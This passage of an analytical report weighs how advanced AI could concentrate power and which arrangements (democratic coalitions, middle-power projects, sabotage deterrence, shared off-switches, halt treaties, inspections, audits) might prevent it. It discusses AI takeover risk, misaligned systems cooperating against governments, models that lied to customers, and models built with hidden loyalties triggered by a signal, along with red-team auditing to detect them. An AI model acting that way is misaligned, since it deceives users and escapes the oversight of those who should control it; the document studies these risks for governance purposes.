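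The gains could be much larger in a future with more resources. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had all the other reachable galaxies, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

Concentrated power makes such trades less likely because fewer views have someone to bargain for them. If one person in 1,000 holds some view, a random group of 25 rulers has only a 2.5 percent chance of including such a person, and people who seize power are not a random group.

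But spreading power doesn't guarantee trade. A majority could ban something a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it. People could also use threats. For example, someone indifferent to animals might threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover made concessions. Forethought warns that, on some moral views, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. Tomasik also notes that bargains reflect power. Animals and future people therefore depend on someone with power caring about them.

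Some parties would also rather gamble than compromise. If a party values resources by the square of the amount, half the resources are worth only a quarter as much to it as all of them, so it would prefer a 50 percent chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare, but a ruler who wants total victory might behave as if he had them.

### Goods that many people value a little

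Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) makes a different argument for spreading power. A moral public good is something, such as less poverty in distant countries, that many people want for moral reasons. Each person may care about it too little to pay for it alone.

Suppose 1,000 people have $100 each. Each values a dollar spent on herself at 1 and a dollar spent protecting a distant forest at 0.01, whoever pays it. If only one person gave her $100 to the forest, she would lose 100 and gain 1, so she keeps it. If everyone gives, the forest receives $100,000, which is worth 1,000 to each of them, ten times as much as keeping the money.

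| Who controls the $100,000 | Amount the forest receives | Value to each person |
|---|---|---|
| A dictator | $0 | 100,000 to the dictator, 0 to everyone else |
| 1,000 people acting separately | $0 | 100 |
| 1,000 people who vote to tax themselves | $100,000 | 1,000 |

The tax is necessary to prevent free riding, since a person who kept her $100 while the other 999 gave theirs would get the equivalent of $1,099. Joint funding is worthwhile only if more than 100 people share the cost, because each person values a dollar spent on the forest a hundredth as much as a dollar spent on herself.

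In an example from Forethought, 10 billion people have $100 trillion in total, and each values a private good 5 billion times as much as a shared one. They spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they can coordinate and nothing if they can't. A dictator also spends nothing on it.

These results depend on people always wanting more for themselves. Consider 50 people with $100 each, none of whom wants more than $60 for herself. Even if they coordinate, a dollar for the forest is worth only 0.5 to each contributor, so they meet their own needs first and give the remaining $2,000. A dictator with the same wants and all $5,000 would keep $60 and give $4,940. Forethought accepts that in such cases one ruler can fund more of a shared good. Many people also seem to give a fixed share of their income whatever it achieves, in which case neither spreading power nor coordination would change the total.

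Today's richest people don't behave much like the generous dictator. *Convergence and Compromise* puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return.

People might also coordinate on something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers too harshly. But if their shared goal is good, the argument supports both spreading power and keeping governments that can collect taxes, because thousands of independent states that couldn't make one another contribute would protect the forest no better than the selfish dictator did.

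### One Western AGI project or several

In early 2026 the US Department of War and Anthropic clashed over military use of AI, which brought the idea of nationalising AI companies into public debate, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for nationalisation, arguing that oligarchs should not control something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. A government takeover would reduce the owners' power, but it could give more power to a head of government, where nonplus sees most of the risk.

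Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines the closely related question of whether the US government should have a single project train the most advanced models, either by merging the existing projects or by shutting down all but the leading one. It compares the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single project would have no Western rivals to beat, although teams inside it might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit of removing this rivalry may be modest because regulation could also restrain the companies. Competition can also improve safety if companies expose one another's failures or publish safety research to look responsible. A critic in the online discussion of the essay later became less hopeful that competition would improve safety, because customers had kept using capable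 models that lied to them.

Pooling American compute in one project might lengthen the US lead over China and allow a pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own compute in response, or try to slow the project by blockading Taiwan. And if the American government had created the project to beat China, it might find a pause politically impossible.

A single project would probably be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. One commenter supposes that spies have a 50 percent chance of breaking into any given project. With three projects, the chance that at least one has its model stolen is 87.5 percent. If dividing their efforts cut the spies' chance against each project to 33 percent, the chance of at least one theft would still be 70 percent.

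Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks. In the commenter's example, this would cancel the single project's advantage only if it raised the chance of theft from 50 to 70 percent. But several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as one. A reply in the same discussion suggests that the US government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard.

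It is clearer that the project would concentrate power. No rival Western company would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as building AI systems that are secretly loyal to their developers. The project could keep its best models to itself because it would not need to sell them to keep up with competitors. It would also work more closely with the president, leaving fewer independent centres of power. The government could require it to share its models, but Davidson and Hadshar point out that such safeguards would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and a later government could drop them.

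They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power. They stress that this is very uncertain and that they could be wrong about security, regulation or China's response. They also think that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. They don't consider centralisation inevitable. If AGI brought in more than twice what it cost to develop, for instance, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit.

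### Whether one good AI can protect everyone from a bad one

The main objection to having several projects in the discussion, based on Bostrom's urn analogy, is that each new project is another chance to build a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If attacking is easier than defending, an aligned AI built three months earlier might not help much. A defender of several projects replied that one good project could save the rest by sharing a solution, or by producing evidence of danger that made everyone more careful.

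If five independent projects each have a 40 percent chance of building an aligned AI, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 1 percent chance that all five do. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a single success can protect everyone, and much worse if a single failure can ruin everyone. The dispute is over whether alignment is a best-shot or a weakest-link public good, in the terms used earlier. The difference between having one project and having five would be smaller if the projects used similar methods, since they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

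The defender thought that one success would usually be enough at current capability levels, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons able to end the world. After more conversations about racing, the defender still preferred two projects to one, but also preferred two to six.

A reply in favour of the essay's view suggested that there is a stronger case for merging American and Chinese projects than for merging American projects with each other, because the US government can regulate a race among its own companies but not a race with China. The essay's side also thought the two governments were very unlikely to agree to such a merger.

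### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The likelihood of misalignment is largely a factual question. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from it below 10 percent, so even a perfect arrangement could reduce that risk by less than 10 percentage points. If the risk is 50 percent, a cautious single project could reduce it much more. Human tyrants would also be less of a threat, because they can't rule through AI that doesn't obey them. If nonplus's 23 percent estimate for rule by fewer than 25 people applies only when alignment succeeds, the overall chance of such rule is about 21 percent with a 10 percent risk of misalignment and about 12 percent with a 50 percent risk.

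A participant in the 2024 discussion wrote that there was basically no evidence of AI systems seeking power by default. The later break-in at Hugging Face and the reports of unreleased models that are hard to control make a very low estimate of the risk harder to defend, though they don't show that AI systems seek power.

Evidence could also show how fast rivals catch up. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top American companies have been within a few months of one another, and that an intelligence explosion would make this balance precarious. Competition can keep limiting each company if rivals keep up, but if a few months can become a permanent lead, having several projects now may only delay a monopoly that nobody has designed safeguards for. Even if rivals do keep up, human rivalry might not keep the AI systems in check. Cotra warns that severely misaligned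 systems running the American and Chinese militaries could cooperate against both governments.

People who agree on all these facts may still disagree about what to do. Suppose one project would carry a 10 percent risk of AI takeover and a 10 percent risk of permanent dictatorship, while several projects would carry risks of 14 and 4 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, several projects are better, because their risks add up to 18 percent instead of 20. If takeover is twice as bad, one project is better, because counting takeover risk double gives totals of 30 for one project and 32 for several. The two options are equally bad when takeover is 1.5 times as bad as dictatorship.

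| Disagreement | Favours fewer deciders | Favours more deciders | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is misalignment? | Likely | Unlikely | Mostly factual |
| Can one aligned AI protect everyone from a misaligned one? | No | Yes | Factual |
| Can rivals keep up with the leader? | No | Yes | Factual |
| Would rulers come to hold good values? | Yes | No | Partly factual, partly moral |
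| How bad is permanent dictatorship compared with AI takeover? | Much less bad | About as bad | Moral |
| Is power without consent wrong even if its holder governs well? | No | Yes | Moral |

Someone who answers yes to the last question has an objection to rule by a few that doesn't depend on any of these probabilities. A dictator who made everyone safe and rich could still take it all away, and the people would have no way to prevent it.

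## Which arrangements could bind the strongest actors and give others a say?

People who object to rule without consent need an arrangement that powerful governments and companies would accept and couldn't easily abandon later. Researchers have proposed several since 2025. Each can be judged by why the strongest actors would join, what would hold them to it once they became even stronger, who else would get a vote or a share, and how a small group could capture it. Holding the strongest to it is usually the hardest part, because most reasons to join disappear if AI makes partners unnecessary.

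### A temporary coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The people running the project have to decide whom its AI systems should obey, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board, at least where the written rules are unclear or someone wants to change them. The board would then control whatever those systems build next. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board soon controls a superintelligence that might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm other states without bloodshed. The board could still give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

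To end up governing everyone, a project would need progress that was very fast, lasted a long time and didn't depend on outside suppliers. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government can watch it and take it over. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war, or by withholding chipmaking equipment until it shared its models. A coalition would be harder to restrain, since it could include the whole chip supply chain. A coalition's joint project is therefore more likely to end up governing everyone, though it is less likely to become a dictatorship.

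Forethought therefore favours a coalition of democratic governments under an explicitly temporary agreement, which members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years, as Intelsat's members did. It expects people to design a better permanent system once they have had more time and help from advanced AI. It holds these views weakly and doesn't claim that such a project would be the best choice overall.

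It gives three reasons for leaving out other countries. First, the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power, and might go ahead alone if others insisted. Second, including every country might make authoritarian rule more likely, because 64 percent of respondents in a 24-country survey liked the idea of a strong leader or the army running their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. Third, going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a 100-million-fold gain, while going from there to 8 billion is only an 80-fold gain. The third argument is weak because almost 99 percent of the world's people would get their say only at the second step.

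The coalition would give each country a fixed share of the votes. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a government could gain control by creating citizens, perhaps digital ones. If a member with 10 percent of the coalition's population doubled its own population every month while the others stayed the same, it would have 64 percent of the total after four months. Fixed shares prevent this, but they could become very unfair as real populations change.

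The majority required affects how easily a few members could capture the project. Suppose the United States had 45 votes out of 100, the European Union 30, Japan 10, and four smaller members 15 between them. Under simple majority rule, the United States and Japan could make every decision by themselves. Under a two-thirds rule, the two countries would also need the EU or nearly all the smaller members, but the United States could block any decision alone.

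If the temporary agreement stayed in force until members agreed on a new one, the United States could keep it indefinitely by blocking any replacement. If the project instead had to stop when the agreement expired, every member would have a reason to bargain, provided that someone could actually stop it. Partners that supplied chips or machines could do so for a while. Shared control would last longer if the AI systems accepted new instructions only with several governments' approval.

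### What excluded countries might do

China and Russia would be outside this coalition, along with most of the world's people. Forethought accepts that the prospect of a world government would make outsiders more likely to steal models, skip safety precautions or attack. It proposes giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty, but little formal power if their governments are authoritarian.

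The assurances have the usual commitment problem. In the earlier bargaining example, the laggard could expect 0.08 of the total value from a race, and a deal might offer it 0.15. It should accept only if it thinks the leader is more than 53 percent likely to keep its word. If it could expect 0.20 from attacking the project, net of its losses, even a guaranteed 0.15 would be too little.

Nuclear weapons give China and Russia some protection if the coalition breaks its promises. Indonesia and Nigeria don't have that protection, so they need assurances more. But they are also less able to attack, which gives the coalition less reason to reassure them.

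### Joint development by middle powers

Middle powers, states with real wealth or key industries but no leading AI developer, could try to build frontier models themselves. Abecassis and colleagues call them "bridge powers" and propose a joint project, but leave the founding governments to decide who joins. They argue that these countries must otherwise either buy foreign AI, which would let the seller copy their data or cut off their service, or go without it and risk falling behind economically and militarily.

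Pooling would save countries money because the cost of training a model, unlike the cost of running it, doesn't grow with the number of users. Ten countries can therefore train one model together for much less than ten separate ones. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the most expensive computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. The EU already plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each. Members of a pool could also share the cost of paying experts to label data, and could bet on new methods instead of matching American spending.

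According to the notes on these projections, the method is unreliable, and there are forecasts of $100 billion or more for a cluster in 2028. The cost of a single training run also excludes most of what a developer spends. Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter of 2026 was already higher than the memo's estimate for the largest run in 2028.

In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a full four-year programme would cost roughly $500 billion. He thinks his chip and data-centre figures could be off by a lot but are probably the right order of magnitude.

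| Item | Cost, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments and subsidies to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Compute to use while the data centres are built | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

The five gigafactories would provide about a sixth of these chips. Even $500 billion comes to only $125 billion a year, while Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The project could manage with less because it wouldn't have to serve billions of customers at first. In October 2026, Canada decided to join Europe's supercomputer programme (McLauchlan, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026), which is a very small step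 towards pooling.

Leicht thinks rich democracies could raise the money but doubts that they could withstand American pressure. The project would need American chips, and at first probably American coding agents too. The US government could withhold both, threaten tariffs or reduce security cooperation. It could also try to persuade a member such as Britain to leave by offering it data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably.

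Leicht would discourage defection by making members pay most of their contribution at the start, with no right to withdraw it. To counter American pressure, members would jointly threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials, which would give Nvidia a reason to lobby for continued sales. But without South Korea, the coalition couldn't withhold most of the world's advanced memory, so its most likely members would have a weaker threat than the full group. Leicht doesn't expect the project to happen. He told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips would be scarcer and the leaders further ahead.

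He prefers deals that trade compute for access to models. A country would let an American developer build a large data centre within a year or two, and the developer would promise to sell it the same models as American customers get. The developer would then have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting that country off. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

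Such deals are much cheaper, but they give access without a vote. A promise of equal access wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, when the US order led Anthropic to switch it off for everyone. A joint project would give its members real control, though its leaders could become another small group. Both Leicht's proposal and the memo would give managers a lot of independence, since slow decisions would ruin the project. In Leicht's version, each government's main link to the project is one senior official.

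### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Deterrence doesn't require the strongest states to join an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI. Rivals could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. A government that expects this has less reason to seek dominance. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation, MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds.

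The clearest trigger for a response would be AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. States would tell one another in advance how they would respond to such steps, build data centres away from cities and avoid making them impossible to sabotage. They could add inspections later. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states would accept inspections only under pressure from deterrence.

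The main criticism is that governments can't see their rivals' progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A country buying chips for an ordinary cloud service could also appear to be racing to superintelligence. If the chance of such a false alarm is 2 percent a month, there is a 52 percent chance of at least one within three years. Spying on a project also makes it easier to copy.

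Events in 2026 support this criticism. METR had weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff, but could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar estimate with less cooperation, and might order an attack based on that estimate.

Researchers at RAND raised another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up under threat or continues and is sabotaged. If sabotage brings no other loss, even a small chance of avoiding it makes continuing the better choice. Deterrence therefore needs a further penalty, such as the loss of expensive data centres or the risk of war.

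Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and fear of a rival's breakthrough would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that clear warnings at least give states steps to take before war and force an ambitious rival to spend money on protection. They also cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They are right about the dangers of any race, but this doesn't show that preparing to attack makes one safer, and planners who have prepared an attack may be quicker to recommend it.

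Deterrence could also become less stable over time. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it works only if each side can see enough of the other's project and can sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence will depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. AI that finds and repairs software flaws could make projects that resistant to cyberattacks.

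Some researchers would rely on resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without restricting AI progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurances. Stronger defences would give rivals less reason to attack but would also remove the vulnerability MAIM depends on, so governments would have to choose between the two approaches for their data centres.

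### Off-switches in many hands

Only states that can spy on and sabotage a superpower have any influence under MAIM. A later proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would spread this influence by putting most frontier compute in a few monitored sites under an international organisation. About 30 percent of members could together shut the sites down remotely. The organisation could punish violators by cutting off their access to its models, and the strongest members could still bomb the sites as a last resort.

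With 20 members and one vote each, any six could stop a project. A superpower that wanted to protect a dangerous project would have to win over or intimidate 15 members, compared with ten if a shutdown needed a majority. The low threshold wouldn't cause many honest mistakes. If each member had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe project dangerous, six or more would do so only about 1 percent of the time. But six members could together threaten a shutdown to get concessions on trade or territory.

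The larger problem is getting the United States to hand over its compute. Under the proposal, states such as France and Britain could press for cooperation by announcing in advance that they would respond to dangerous projects with escalating measures, up to missile strikes. The American government might respond by protecting its data centres and speeding up AI development. If the organisation were created, whoever took over its sites would control most of the world's frontier compute, unless the off-switches still worked.

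### Treaties to halt superintelligence

A halt treaty would ban anyone from building superintelligence until people knew how to do so safely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has drafted one. Under its draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Another plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposes prohibiting superintelligence for about 20 years and banning AI systems that substantially improve other AI systems or can reliably escape human control.

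The two powers would have to believe that winning the race would probably ruin the winner too. If they did, they would be in an assurance game, and each would mainly need proof that the other was keeping its promise. If either thought it could win safely, joining the treaty would mean giving up that victory. The leader would also object to a long halt that let others catch up, and followers might object to limits that kept them permanently behind.

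Critics' main concern is secret violations. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. An AI programme might need far fewer people. The treaty would help a careless state if it continued in secret while more careful states stopped.

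| Proposal | Why the strongest would join | What binds them later | Who else gets a vote or share | How a small group could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | They keep the most votes and share costs | Partners' supplies, and shared control of the AI if it works | Other members vote, and outsiders get promised benefits | The largest members outvote the rest, or managers change whom the AI obeys |
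| Middle-power project | They wouldn't, though they might tolerate it | Competition and the threat to withhold supplies | Members only | Its independent managers escape control |
| MAIM | They don't have to | Fear of sabotage | Only states able to carry out sabotage | Leaders misuse AI at home, below the level that triggers sabotage |
| Shared off-switches | Fear of rivals, or outside pressure | Shutdown by a minority of members | All members | Someone takes over the sites and disables the switches |
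| Halt treaty | Fear that nobody could control superintelligence | Inspections and penalties | All members, depending on the voting rules | Officials grant exemptions to favoured projects |

### What inspectors can and can't check

A treaty needs inspectors, and so does any deterrence that relies on more than spying. Physical things are the easiest to check. A few companies make all the advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later confirm its location. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat. Hendrycks and Khoja point to early progress on confirming chips' locations and on using AI to help inspect data centres.

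A register that started now would miss chips that smugglers had already delivered. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s has been smuggled into China alone, while Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips. Inspectors would have to find the smuggled chips or accept that a large secret project was possible.

Inspectors would also find it harder to learn what a chip was doing than where it was. The same chips can train a forbidden model, run an old one or predict the weather, and proving what they are being used for may reveal customers' data or a developer's methods. Inspectors could compare a sample of the calculations with the owner's records, but only if the owner let them. They can't inspect ideas in a researcher's head, and better ideas reduce the number of chips needed. If improvements in training and later refinements together cut that number tenfold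 a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need 1,000 in two years, and it could spread them among several buildings.

Signatories that are more worried about losing control can accept less reliable checks. In Katzke and Futerman's comparison, a leader that puts its own risk of losing control at 3 percent, and thinks its rival would start a secret project 20 percent of the time, needs inspectors to catch more than 85 percent of such projects early enough to act. If it puts its own risk at 10 percent, they need to catch only half.

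Counting chips also doesn't show whose instructions a model follows. A government could comply with every limit on training and still use the permitted AI to rig elections or plan a coup.

### Benefits that the leader can't take back

Inspections can show that a state is restraining its programme, but the state also needs to trust that it will receive the promised benefits. Suppose it would give up a programme it values at 8 for benefits it values at 15. If all the benefits come at the end and it sees a 50% chance that the leader will deliver them, their expected value is 7.5, which is less than 8, so it refuses. If they all come at the start, the leader has to worry that the state will take them and keep its programme.

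The leader and the other state could make the exchange in ten steps, with the leader providing 1.5 of benefits for 0.8 of restraint each time. If the state stopped as soon as the leader failed to provide the benefits, it would lose at most 0.8. This works only while the state can still restart its programme, so it doesn't protect a state that has fallen too far behind to catch up.

Some benefits are harder to take back than others. A leading country can switch off other countries' access to a model overnight. It can't easily remove a data centre from another country or erase a downloaded model that runs there, although it can refuse to sell replacement chips. Shares in an AI company would give other countries income as long as the company's home government respected foreign ownership. A vote over how the AI operates would be the most secure benefit, because a country with a vote could help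 block a later attempt to withdraw the other benefits.

Past promises to share benefits have a poor record. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, note that poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but usually haven't received the resulting products, including those for pandemics. Space technology has also brought these countries little, despite the UN's call for exploration to benefit everyone. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that AI benefits could become another way for the United States and China to compete for client states, which would concentrate power further.

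Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking for countries with enough leverage to demand better terms. India is their main example, because it was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. India's government could make access to that market conditional on data centres in India or a say in how companies run their models. But this leverage lasts only while companies need Indian customers' money, so India would do better to exchange it soon for something durable.

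### Safeguards inside states and companies

States can fully comply with a treaty while a president or chief executive gains sole control of the AI it allows. Preventing this requires domestic safeguards, including audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties, shared access to the best models, and several suppliers for important government work.

An auditor looking for a secret loyalty needs more than the finished model, which might behave well until it receives a particular signal. Training data, instructions and records of who changed them would help. To test the auditors, one team could plant loyalties in practice models and another could look for them. Suppose the chance that a real model has a hidden loyalty is 10 percent, and the auditors find 80 percent of planted ones and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing in the real model, the chance falls to about 2 percent. A real plotter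 may hide a loyalty better than a practice team, so the true figure could be higher.

Sharing access to advanced AI would make it harder for a few officials to outplan everyone else. A law could require that whenever the president's staff get a new model, the legislature, the courts and the official auditors get it too. These bodies could then use it to check the government's claims or look for signs of a plot. But each extra user adds to the risk of theft or misuse, so access to the most dangerous abilities would need to be narrower. Opposition legislators should still have that access, because a group of only the president's allies would provide little protection.

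If an army buys its AI from several suppliers, someone plotting a coup has to compromise more than one company. Suppose it buys from three, each with a 10 percent chance of having built in a secret loyalty. If a coup needs the systems of at least two, the risk falls from 10 percent with a single supplier to 2.8 percent. If any one company's systems were enough, the risk would rise to 27 percent, so the army also has to divide control among them. And if all three companies built on the same underlying model, a loyalty hidden in that model could affect them all.

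Of these safeguards, only audits have won some international support, and only in a general form. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, commits six governments and ten companies to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google, Meta or SpaceX.

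The declaration names loss of control among the risks to evaluate, and an evaluator with enough access could also look for hidden loyalties. But evaluators depend on the company for that access. One of the researchers in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals had been the company's technical contact for METR, and OpenAI could replace him whenever it liked. A legal right to see models and records would make auditors less dependent on the company's cooperation. The US government would have to grant that right at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it didn't sign the Paris declaration, which left oversight to each country's own authorities.
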